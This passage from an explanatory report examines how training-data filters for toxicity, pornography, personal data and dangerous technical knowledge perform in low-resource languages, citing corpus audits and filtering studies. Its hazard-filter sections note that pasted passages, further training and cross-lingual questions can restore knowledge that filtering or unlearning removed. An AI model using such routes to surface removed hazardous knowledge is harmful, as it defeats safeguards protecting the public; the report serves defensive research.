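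Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because researchers use terms like "toxic", "abusive" and "hateful" almost interchangeably. A lower score in one language may reflect a definition that is harder to apply rather than a worse classifier.

### Why accuracy falls

#### Few labels, and expensive ones

Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers as labellers because the usual online platforms have hardly any workers who speak African languages. Twitter's search tools supported only two of the 15 languages, so the team searched for hateful tweets using keywords collected from native speakers and from the followers of social media influencers.

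The test set for each language needed at least 100 tweets of each kind. Yoruba had 150 hateful tweets, which left at most 50 for training and tuning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached an F1 of 53% on hateful Yoruba tweets with 20 labelled examples in its prompt, so a model can identify at least some of them.

The number of labels only partly explains how well a classifier performs. Zulu had 147 hateful tweets, about as few as Yoruba, but an F1 of 80%. Almost all of the Zulu hate targeted people's ethnicity, while the Yoruba hate was spread over ethnicity, politics, religion and other targets. A few dozen examples may be enough for a classifier to learn one kind of hatred but not six. Training on all the languages together also helped, raising the Zulu score by 11 points over training on Zulu alone.

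Label quality also limits a classifier, because it can't match both labels when two native speakers disagree about a tweet. The people who labelled Somali and Tigrinya tweets scored only 0.46 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

#### Words broken into pieces

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. A tokenizer trained mostly on English may break an ordinary Yoruba word into several pieces that mean little on their own, and the embedding then contains less information about the text.

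The effect is clearest when a model's pretraining data lacks the script. AfriBERTa, a model for African languages, was pretrained without any Arabic script. After training on the labelled tweets, it had an F1 of 30% in Algerian Arabic, compared with 61% for AfroXLMR. Part of that gap is due to AfriBERTa's lack of Arabic pretraining text, not just its tokenizer. Muhammad and colleagues credit the best result in Yoruba to a tokenizer designed for African languages.

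#### Insults that depend on local knowledge

*Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A classifier that receives only the text has no direct information about where the writer lives. When Muhammad and colleagues gathered Hausa tweets using keywords like this one, most of the results were neutral.

Other insults contain no offensive word. The labellers marked a Xhosa tweet as religious hate because it told someone that he didn't know which way the church door faced and had never been to Sunday school. They marked a Tigrinya tweet as ethnic hate because it asked whether the Tigrayans had no one like Bismarck, who unified Germany. An English classifier would probably rate a literal English translation of either insult as harmless.

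#### Comments are not web pages

Most labelled examples are short posts, while a training corpus consists mainly of articles, product pages, forum threads and other long texts. A classifier that works well on posts can perform badly on such a corpus. Jansen and colleagues trained classifiers on nearly 80,000 English tweets, about half labelled harmful, and the best ones had F1 scores of around 90% on other tweets. When they ran two of these on a gigabyte of English web text from OSCAR, DistilBERT flagged 78.7% of it as harmful and fastText flagged 74.8%.

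OSCAR's website blocklist had tagged only 23 documents in the same gigabyte as adult. The blocklist misses a lot and does not cover hate, but it is implausible that three quarters of the web is harmful. If the classifiers' error rate of about 10% on tweets had carried over to web pages, they would have flagged about 10% of the documents. They apparently failed to separate harmful web pages from harmless ones at all.

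Jansen and colleagues next trained fastText on 3,292 web pages with OSCAR's adult tag and 3,420 harmless texts from sources such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and e-mails. The classifier had an F1 of 91% in testing but still flagged 65.4% of the gigabyte. One likely reason is that all the harmful examples came from the web crawl and none of the harmless ones did. The classifier could have scored well by learning to recognize pages from the crawl, in which case it would flag most of them.

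These failures occurred in English, with tens of thousands of labels. A Swahili classifier built from tweets could fail in the same way, and fewer researchers would be able to notice.

### Searching for pages that resemble pornography

After these failures, Jansen and colleagues gave up on teaching a program to tell two kinds of text apart. They trained a small language model only on pages with the adult tag, and measured how well it could predict other pages. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N words, w₁ to w_N, it is:

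perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

Here p is the model's predicted probability for each word, and the sum runs over all N words. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means that the text is easy for the model to predict, and so resembles its training text.

Developers had already used perplexity to select good text. They trained a model on Wikipedia and dropped pages with high perplexity, because those pages looked least like an encyclopedia. Jansen and colleagues reversed this and flagged pages with low perplexity under a model of adult text. Their simple model predicted each word from the few words before it, so it could score a gigabyte of text in about 50 seconds.

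| Method | Training text | F1 in testing | Share of the gigabyte flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| fastText | Tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| fastText | Adult web pages and harmless text from other sources | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | Adult web pages | 99% | 1.0% |

A share of 1% is far more believable than 75%, but it does not show that the method flagged the right pages. Jansen and colleagues also tested the method on a part of OSCAR not used for training. The false positive and false negative columns in their results seem to be swapped, since they describe the "false negatives" as newly discovered harmful pages. If so, the method flagged 1,229 of 119,280 documents, including only 4 of the 31 that already had the adult tag. Its recall on pages from known adult sites was therefore just 13%, though that is about 12 times better than flagging the same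 number of pages at random. The paper reports no manual check of the other 1,225 flagged pages, so the method's precision is unknown.

The 99% in testing probably overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. The harmless test texts again came from outside the web crawl, which made them easy to separate. The adult pages in the validation set also all had a perplexity of 4.22 or less, which is remarkably low for such a simple model on unseen text. Many of them may have been near-copies of pages in the training set, as adult sites often reuse the same text. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned only the kinds of adult content found in their source files.

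The OSCAR project's *Dataset Card for OSCAR 23.01* (2023) lists detection of harmful or adult content among the corpus's new features. Each document can have a perplexity score, and the project's *OSCAR Quickstart* explains that a lower score means a higher chance of such content. As with the adult tags, users have to decide how to use the score.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method only in English, but they argue that it is independent of language and could work in 35 of OSCAR's languages. It needs no labels from native speakers because its examples come from a website blocklist, but it also reproduces the blocklist's mistakes. A French model would learn from the pages of *Têtu*, an LGBTQ+ magazine that the blocklist wrongly included, and could flag similar pages on sites that are not on the blocklist. The method would also detect little abusive text, because its examples are almost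 all pornography.

The main obstacle is the shortage of adult text for training. The English model was trained on 136 megabytes. An earlier version trained on about 14 megabytes had an F1 of only 78%, even on the easy test. In OSCAR, four languages (English, Swedish, Russian and French) have at least 136 megabytes of text tagged as adult, and 18 have at least 14. Hindi has 7.6 megabytes, Amharic has 11 kilobytes (about two printed pages), and Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer have none listed.

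## Filters for personal data and for dangerous technical knowledge

A page with no pornography or abuse can still reveal that a named woman has HIV, or contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Developers usually mask personal details and keep the rest of the page, but filters for dangerous technical knowledge usually remove the whole document.

### What a pattern can find

The simplest personal-data filter is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a piece of text. An e-mail address is letters, digits and a few symbols, then @, then a domain name with a dot in it. An IP address, which identifies a device on the internet, is usually four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. Both look the same on an Amharic page as on an English one, so the same patterns work in any language. But an IP address pattern also matches a software version such as 10.2.0.4,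 and a simple e-mail pattern misses an address typed as "neema at example dot com".

The formats of phone and identity numbers vary by country. A United States social security number has nine digits, usually written in groups of three, two and four. Nigerian national identification numbers and mobile numbers in their domestic form both have 11 digits, so a rule that looks only for 11 digits cannot tell them apart. Bengali writers may use Bengali numerals, which a pattern for the digits 0 to 9 will not match.

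Filters for personal data need rules written for each country, and the defaults can favour the United States. By default, *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, looks for US social security numbers and US bank account numbers. It also looks for IBANs, an international format for bank account numbers that is most common in Europe and the Middle East. Kenya, Tanzania and Nigeria do not issue IBANs, and many Kenyans and Tanzanians keep money in mobile accounts that use a phone number as the account number.

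### Why names are harder

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained model that uses the surrounding words to judge whether each word is part of a name. The model learns from sentences in which people have marked the names. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing computer code, reports that the team's text patterns could find only e-mail addresses, IP addresses and secret keys. For names, the team trained a detector on labelled examples, and it reached an F1 score of more than 90%.

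The same pipeline ignored any name without a space in it, presumably to avoid masking ordinary words in code. On general web text, that rule would miss names in Chinese script and the single names that many Indonesians have.

A filter can find personal names with a list of known names, without labelled sentences, but many names are also ordinary words. In Swahili, *Neema* means "grace" and *Baraka* means "blessing", so a filter that lists both would wrongly mask ordinary words throughout the religious pages that make up much of many small-language corpora. Capital letters help to separate the two uses in Swahili and English, but Amharic, Hindi and Khmer have no capitals.

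### What the large corpora mask

FineWeb2 masks only personal data that pattern matching can find in any language. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes its English predecessor, reports that the public release masks e-mail addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb2, states that the same masking applies there and notes that names and phone numbers may remain. People can use an online form to request the removal of their details, but they would first have to know that the corpus includes their page.

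Apertus also masks IBANs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted mathematics and computer code, where the patterns produced too many false matches. Neither project limits the masking to particular languages, so it is one of the few filters that apply equally to Yoruba and German pages, although the IBAN rule protects Germans far more than Nigerians.

HPLT 3.0 covers almost 200 languages, but Oepen and colleagues only annotate the personal data in it.

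### A page with its e-mail address masked

In this invented example, a Swahili community website posts an appeal: Neema Joseph, 34, from the village of Mwangazani, has been taking medicine for HIV since March and needs bus fare to her clinic. Readers who want to help can write to her brother or send money to his phone.

| Detail on the page | What it takes to find it | After masking as in Apertus |
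|---|---|---|
| The brother's e-mail address | One pattern for all languages | Masked |
| His phone number | Tanzanian number formats, or a model that reads Swahili | Still there |
| Neema's name | A model that recognizes names in Swahili | Still there |
| Her village | A model that recognizes places in Swahili | Still there |
| Her illness and treatment | A model that recognizes health details | Still there |

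The filter has removed the least sensitive item. The remaining details almost certainly identify one person, even without her surname. If 1,500 women and girls live in the village and one in 100 is called Neema, there are about 15 Neemas. With ages spread evenly over 60 years, the expected number aged 34 is only 0.25, so a second 34-year-old Neema is unlikely.

Removing her name and village would help most, because readers could no longer connect the illness to a particular person. Both require a model that can read Swahili.

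### How well a trained filter does

OpenAI has released such a model for anyone to download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of detail that the model detects, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, but not health. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, and its intended uses include preparing text for model training.

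The team tested it on sentences that GPT models had written in 13 languages, with 781 to 971 examples per language. The table covers seven of these languages.

| Language | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Hindi | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| Urdu | 87.7% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Bengali | 87.5% | 85.1% | 86.3% |
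| Western Punjabi | 85.3% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Hausa | 80.1% | 72.0% | 75.8% |

Hausa had the lowest score of the 13 languages. At these rates, the filter would miss about 200 of 1,000 personal details in a Hausa corpus, compared with about 70 of 1,000 in a Portuguese one. It would also mask about 310 harmless pieces of text in the Hausa corpus.

A second test placed a clue such as "my home number is" just before each personal detail. Recall was 95.6% in English and between 71.5% and 82.1% in 11 other languages. Recall in Portuguese, at 76.0%, was barely higher than in Bengali, at 74.1%. This seems to be a different divide, between English and every other language tested, large or small. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because de Bourcy and colleagues also report an English recall of 86.3% on what appear to be the same 1,181 examples.

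The English results also show how much the filter relies on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home number is" came first, 57% when the clue came afterwards and 32% when there was none. Names were easier, at 99% with the clue first and 89% without one. Addresses were the hardest, at 41% even with the clue first, so the filter might well leave Neema's village in the text. To work on Swahili text, a filter that relies on such phrases has to recognize their Swahili equivalents.

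All of these tests use invented text. Real Hausa forum posts have irregular spelling and stretches of English, so recall on them is probably lower. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. However, training on a few labeled examples may help a lot. On an English dataset of legal and medical questions with its own definition of personal data, the filter's F1 rose from 54.5% to 87.9% after training on 1% of the examples. It is unclear whether this would work as well for Hausa, since the model would have to learn more of the language as well as a new definition.

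### Two hazard filters from 2025

Dangerous technical knowledge is harder to define than an e-mail address, because much of it overlaps with ordinary science. Two teams published filters for it in August 2025, and both measured their success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons development but fairly harmless in itself.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for dangerous biological knowledge. To build the first stage, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biological topics. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus with no further check. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples then read the rest and decided which to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed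 to train the model on the filtered corpus.

For the main part of the training data, the team used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They preferred losing harmless biology texts to missing something dangerous. On the smaller, more specialized set of texts used at the end of training, they tried the word list both with and without the classifier. The word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier lowered this to 4.96%, clearing almost half of the flagged documents.

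The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and did so for more than ten times longer than models protected only by post-training.

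Filtering did not stop a model from using a dangerous passage that someone pasted into the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a pasted passage.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The team compared six ways of scoring documents, from matching a list of sensitive names to prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate them. Claude did best, with an F1 of 96%, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 94%, so the team used it.

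Their filter cut the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Adding Claude as a second check on the small model's decisions made the filter worse, and the WMDP score even rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents, which language models had written. The toxicity classifiers trained on tweets had a similar problem, and a hazard filter tested only on synthetic Swahili could fail for the same reason.

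### The later designs and their data

Two later studies use medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page about a football club could lose a paragraph on knee surgery and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if developers set a low threshold for removing text and accept losing more harmless text. That loss is more serious in a language that has little text to begin with.

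Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the corpus and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Most of this work uses English data. O'Brien and colleagues used DCLM, an English web corpus, and a classifier built on a model trained mainly on English. Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu, also in English. Chen and colleagues do not state which languages their data contained. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how, so outsiders cannot tell whether those filters cover other languages.

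Widely spoken languages can also lack filters for dangerous technical knowledge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe filtering Apertus's training data for website owners' consent, personal data and toxicity, but they describe no filter for dangerous technical knowledge, even in English.

### Knowledge that returns in another language

In a multilingual corpus, an English hazard filter could remove an English article but leave its Russian translation. Scientific names and abbreviations often stay the same across languages, so an English word list would catch some documents in other languages by accident. It would catch fewer in languages that respell these terms in their own script.

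O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise technical knowledge because such knowledge comes from few documents. If they are right, a few copies that the filter misses in another language could undo much of the benefit, provided the model can transfer what it learns between languages.

The most direct evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts, many of them about invented authors, in one language at a time. They then made the models unlearn the facts in that language and tested them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured what was left with this ratio:

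R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The subscript FT stands for the model that learned the facts, U for the same model after unlearning, and O for a comparison model that was never trained on them. R is 1 if unlearning had no effect, and 0 if the model behaves as though it had never learned the facts.

| Unlearning method | Removed in the original language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
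|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

All three methods worked almost perfectly in the original language but left some knowledge behind in other languages. Most of the languages where removal worked worst were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult. Removal in one script could even fail to carry over to another script of the same language. After a model unlearned a fact through questions in romanized Hindi, the probability of the right answer fell from 54% to below 0.1% for a romanized question, but only from 98% to 96% for the same question in Devanagari.

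Other studies also report that unlearning transfers only partly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected the language used for it, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. In its review of earlier work, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes limited and inconsistent transfer from English. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) links transfer to a shared script, a shared language family and the amount of each language in the pretraining data.

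Unlearning differs from filtering, however, because the model first acquires the knowledge, and the later training may block only some ways of retrieving it. A filtered model is never trained on the removed text, so if a piece of knowledge appeared only in English and the filter caught every copy, asking in Swahili would not retrieve it. In that case, the table above probably overstates how much would survive an English filter.

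How well knowledge spreads between languages in the first place matters more for filters, and Skow and colleagues measured that too. Learning a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and only 0.09 when both were. A model that had learned something dangerous from Russian text might therefore reveal little in English, but more to someone who asked in English for an answer in Russian and then machine-translated it.

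These gains come from training small models directly on a set of facts, which teaches those facts much more effectively than including them on one page among billions. But a model can still learn a surprising amount from scattered text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents.

### How much dangerous text is there to remove?

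Text in small languages may contain very little dangerous technical knowledge. Researchers in Tanzania or Ethiopia mostly publish in English, and so do specialists in many larger countries. Bible and Wikipedia pages dominate most of FineWeb2's subsets, and Oepen and colleagues found that biblical pages made up more than half of the documents in up to 25 of HPLT 3.0's languages. Bible and Wikipedia pages are unlikely to contain much advanced weapons knowledge.

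Many of these subsets are also tiny. Penedo and colleagues report that only 474 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs have more than 1,000 documents. The other 1,394 therefore have at most 1.4 million documents in total, less than 0.03% of the corpus.

Suppose a developer's corpus contains 1,000 documents that explain the same dangerous technique: 900 in English, 95 in other large languages such as Russian and Spanish, and five in low-resource languages. An English filter with 95% recall would leave 45 of the English documents and all 100 of the others. Extending the filter to the other large languages at the same recall would remove about 90 more, and covering every low-resource language would remove at most another five. Skow and colleagues' results also support covering the other large languages first, since facts learned in Spanish spread to other languages better than facts learned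 in any other language they tried.

The five remaining documents could still matter if the training recipe repeats small languages many times, as mT5's did. Apertus kept its languages in their natural proportions, so the documents would have little effect there. Machine translation could also increase the number of such documents, because a website that automatically translates English articles into 50 languages would publish technical text that no local specialist wrote.

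These arguments are about what the corpora are likely to contain, and counting websites tests them only indirectly. Neither of the 2025 hazard-filter studies counted dangerous documents in low-resource languages. The speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 looked for pornography, garbled or unnatural text, and text in the wrong language, but had no category for dangerous technical content.

If an expert read 1,000 random Swahili pages and found nothing dangerous, up to about 0.3% of the corpus could still be dangerous, or 3,000 pages in a corpus of a million. It would be more efficient to search for technical terms first and have someone who knows both Swahili and biology read the matches.

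## What audits found in low-resource corpora

A missing filter matters only if the corpus contains harmful content. Measuring how much pornography or abuse is in a Swahili or Wolof corpus requires people to read samples of it, and few teams have done this for more than a handful of languages. In the largest audit, pornography was common in some low-resource subsets of one corpus and almost absent from the low-resource subsets of another.

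### Fifty-one volunteers and 205 language subsets

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from 205 language subsets of five public corpora. Two of these, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text for training language models. The other three contain pairs of sentences in two languages, usually English and one other, for training translation systems. The pairs in CCAligned come from web pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, those in ParaCrawl from selected websites, mostly in European languages, and those in WikiMatrix from Wikipedia.

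For each subset, a volunteer read a random sample of about 100 lines, or the whole subset if it was smaller. Lines ranged from a single word to a short paragraph. The volunteer marked each line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language, or "not language", a label that covered broken characters, product codes and names standing alone. Volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic lines separately, so a line could be both pornographic and "not language".

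Together, the volunteers were fluent in about 70 languages, and they used dictionaries and web searches for the others. To test this approach, the team had non-speakers repeat some of the fluent speakers' work. On CCAligned, the two groups agreed 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. The team reported no similar test for the pornography and offensiveness flags. A non-speaker with a dictionary could probably recognize most pornography but could easily miss an insult.

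The team audited at least the ten smallest subsets of each corpus and added languages for which it had speakers. Because this selection was not random, the averages below apply only to the audited subsets and could be quite different for the whole corpora.

### Two ways to average the results

Kreutzer and colleagues combined the results for each corpus in two ways. If r is the share of pornographic lines in a language's sample, n is the number of lines in that language's whole subset, and L is the number of languages audited, then:

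macro average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L) / L

micro average = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_L r_L) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L)

The macro average counts every language equally, and the micro average counts each language in proportion to its size. Suppose a corpus has 990,000 English lines, 1% of them pornographic, and 10,000 Wolof lines, 21% of them pornographic. The macro average is 11%, but the micro average is 1.2% because almost all the lines are English. If developers train a model on extra text from small languages, as mT5's developers did, the pornographic share of what it sees will fall somewhere between the two averages.

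| Corpus | Subsets audited | Pornographic, macro | Pornographic, micro | Offensive, macro | Offensive, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 5.30% | 2.86% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 0.63% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 0.48% | 1.63% | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| mC4 | 48 | 0.36% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

In CCAligned and mC4, the macro average is higher than the micro average, so the smaller languages had more pornography than the largest ones. In OSCAR, the micro average is more than three times the macro average, so the pornography was mainly in the largest languages.

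Two of the macro averages do not match the paper's own results for individual languages. Averaging the 65 CCAligned rates gives 3.7%, and averaging the OSCAR rates gives 0.33%. Dividing the sum of the CCAligned rates by 45 instead of 65 would give 5.3%, so the team may have left out subsets for which nobody recorded an answer. The lower figures would not change the direction of either gap.

### Nine CCAligned languages above 10%

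Kreutzer and colleagues write that more than 10% of the sample was pornographic in 11 CCAligned languages, but their full results show only nine. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the next-highest rate is 8.1%, for Javanese.

| Language | Sentence pairs in the subset | Pornographic | Correct | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 22,206 | 24% | 2% | 29% |
| Wolof | 88,441 | 18% | 0% | 95% |
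| Latvian | 4,850,957 | 14% | 59% | 3% |
| Nepali | 487,155 | 14% | 47% | 30% |
| Swati | 22,960 | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Afrikaans | 1,504,061 | 12% | 63% | 4% |
| Mongolian | 566,885 | 12% | 33% | 18% |
| Central Kurdish | 52,297 | 11% | 4% | 48% |
| Tswana | 71,253 | 10% | 0% | 63% |

Most of the nine are low-resource languages, and four are African languages with fewer than 100,000 pairs. However, the rate does not rise steadily as subsets get smaller. Volunteers found no pornography in the 15 subsets with fewer than 10,000 pairs. The average was 8.6% in the 11 subsets with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, 2.9% in the 18 with 100,000 to a million, and 4.4% in the 21 with more than a million.

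The way CCAligned finds its pairs may explain some of this. It matches web pages whose addresses differ only in the language code, and a large commercial pornography site often has versions in dozens of languages, many of them machine-translated, at such addresses. In a language with little other translated text, a few of these sites could supply a large part of the subset. The audit did not trace the pornographic lines back to their sites, so this explanation is untested.

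### Why a Wolof filter might not have helped

The lack of a Wolof word list or toxicity classifier probably doesn't explain most of the 18% of the Wolof sample that was pornographic. 95% of the sample was not language, which for a sentence pair means that at least one side had no real linguistic content. Even if the 5% of pairs with language on both sides were all pornographic, the other 13 percentage points must have come from pairs that were partly or wholly junk.

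The lines on the Wolof side averaged 27 characters. Many of the pornographic lines were probably performers' names, tags or fragments of titles. A Wolof word list would have had hardly any Wolof words to match, and a classifier trained on Wolof tweets would have been scoring text unlike its training data. A website blocklist could have caught these lines by the addresses of the pages they came from.

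Better language identification might also have removed the pornography. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a stronger language identifier and ran it on the CCAligned subsets in which fewer than half the pairs were correct. The median share of correct pairs rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. In Oromo, the share rose from 2% to 33%, and the subset shrank from 22,000 pairs to about 1,000. The team did not report how much of the pornography the filtering removed.

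In Latvian and Afrikaans, by contrast, most pairs were correct, with average lengths of 84 and 105 characters, so much of the pornography was probably in readable sentences. A filter that works in those languages would have a good chance of catching it.

### OSCAR had more pornography in French than in Swahili

The audited version of OSCAR came from a single Common Crawl archive of November 2018. Its makers sorted the lines by language and removed duplicates but did not filter the content, so it gives a rough idea of how much pornography unfiltered web text contains in each language.

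The highest rates of pornography were 5% in French, 4% in Dutch, 3% in Spanish and 2% in Italian. Telugu, Chinese and English had about 1% each. All seven are among the 11 audited subsets with more than a million lines. The volunteers found no pornography in the 40 smaller subsets.

The absence of pornographic lines means little for 25 of those 40 subsets, because each had fewer than 100 lines in total. The Somali subset had 42 lines, none of them in Somali. The volunteers read about 1,600 lines from the other 15 subsets, which included Swahili, Amharic and Afrikaans, and found no pornographic lines. They would have found about 25 at the average rate for the 11 largest subsets, which was 1.5%, so the difference between large and small languages in OSCAR is probably real.

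One likely reason is that Bible and Wikipedia pages make up a large share of many small languages' subsets. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, counted the sources of a later corpus, HPLT 2.0. Religious sites supplied 99% of the documents in Dyula, a West African language, and 94% of those in Tumbuka, which is spoken in Malawi and Zambia. Wikipedia supplied 90% of the documents in Santali, an Indian language. The French-language web, by contrast, also contains commercial pages, including pornography.

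The French result also supports the suspicion that the UT1 blocklist misses much of the adult content in French. UT1 matched 0.06% of the French documents in a newer version of OSCAR, while the volunteers had flagged 5% of French lines, about 80 times as much. The comparison is rough because lines and documents are different units and the 5% rests on just five lines in 100. But even a true rate of 1.6%, the low end of the 95% range, would be more than 25 times UT1's figure.

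### Did mC4's word list make a difference?

Only 25 of mC4's languages had a word list. Excluding the four subsets of romanized text, the audit's volunteers checked 13 languages with a list and 31 without. On average, 0.5% of the lines were pornographic in languages with a list, compared with 0.25% in languages without one.

These averages are weak evidence that the list did nothing. They come from nine pornographic lines in the first group and eight in the second, and the languages with a list are mostly the large ones, which had the most pornography in OSCAR to begin with. Comparing the same languages in both corpora is fairer. The volunteers read samples from each corpus in Chinese, Dutch, English, French and Italian, which all have a word list. They flagged about 13 of 500 lines in OSCAR and none of 500 in mC4.

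This is consistent with a word list that works well in large languages. It isn't proof, because the two corpora came from different crawls and mC4 also dropped pages with too little text. The pattern was reversed in Sundanese and Javanese, two Indonesian languages without a list, whose samples had no pornography in OSCAR and about 2% in mC4. Hausa, which also lacks a list, had 2% in mC4. Each of these mC4 rates reflects only two pornographic lines, so they are weak evidence.

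The audit covered eight languages in CCAligned, OSCAR and mC4 alike:

| Language | CCAligned | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Javanese | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Sundanese | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Yoruba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Telugu | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Chinese | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Italian | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Dutch | 0% | 4% | 0% |

How a team collects and cleans its text seems to affect the amount of pornography in a corpus at least as much as the language does. The rate of pornography in Afrikaans was 12% in one corpus and zero in the other two, and Dutch had pornography only in OSCAR. Nepali had 14% in CCAligned but none in ParaCrawl. ParaCrawl's samples in Khmer, Burmese, Somali and Swahili also had none, and its highest rates were 6% in Russian and 5% in Catalan.

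OSCAR and mC4 are the more relevant corpora for language models, since their makers built them to train such models. The audit's most alarming figures, including the finding that 24% of the Oromo text is pornographic, come from a corpus of translations and may not hold for ordinary web text.

### Later inspections mostly covered European languages

The HPLT project, a European consortium that builds open corpora, had people read samples of its last two releases. They read the text after it had been filtered, so their findings show what the filters left in.

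For HPLT 2.0, Burchell and colleagues removed every page on UT1's adult list, as well as documents with fewer than 500 characters, a low quality score or an uncertain language label. The length rule alone would have removed isolated fragments like those in CCAligned's Wolof subset. Native or fluent speakers then read 200 documents in each of 22 languages, and 600 in Russian. They saw only two 500-character excerpts from each document longer than 1,000 characters, so they could have missed pornography elsewhere on a long page.

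In 21 of the 22 languages, between 0% and 2% of the documents were pornographic. In Turkish, 6% were, or about 12 documents out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Turkish is far from low-resource, and the inspection does not show why it had more. The team saw no consistent difference in pornography between older and newer crawls.

Burchell and colleagues also note that no pornography site was among the most common websites in any language, and conclude that their filter worked as expected. But the observation shows only that the filter removed the largest sites, since a thousand small ones could remain without any of them ranking among the most common.

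Oepen and colleagues say they have refined the removal of adult content from HPLT over several releases, but they do not describe how it works. For HPLT 3.0, they had speakers check between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages. They report each result as a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error. The proportion of documents with adult content was below 2% for most languages. It was 2–7% in Norwegian Bokmål and 2–4% in Finnish, the only two languages whose range started above 1%. Serbian had a range of 0–6%, which probably reflects a small sample more than a high rate.

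Yoruba, the only sub-Saharan African language in either inspection, had a range of 0–3%. The HPLT 2.0 inspection included about five languages below the 0.1% line (Asturian, Bengali, Marathi, Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic), and their rates were all 0% or 1%. Neither inspection covered Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Khmer, because each team relied on the languages its members and colleagues spoke. Eighteen of the 23 languages in the later inspection are European.

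The HPLT results look more reassuring than CCAligned's, but they are not directly comparable because HPLT's inspectors counted whole documents after filtering, while Kreutzer's volunteers counted single lines.

### What a clean sample can rule out

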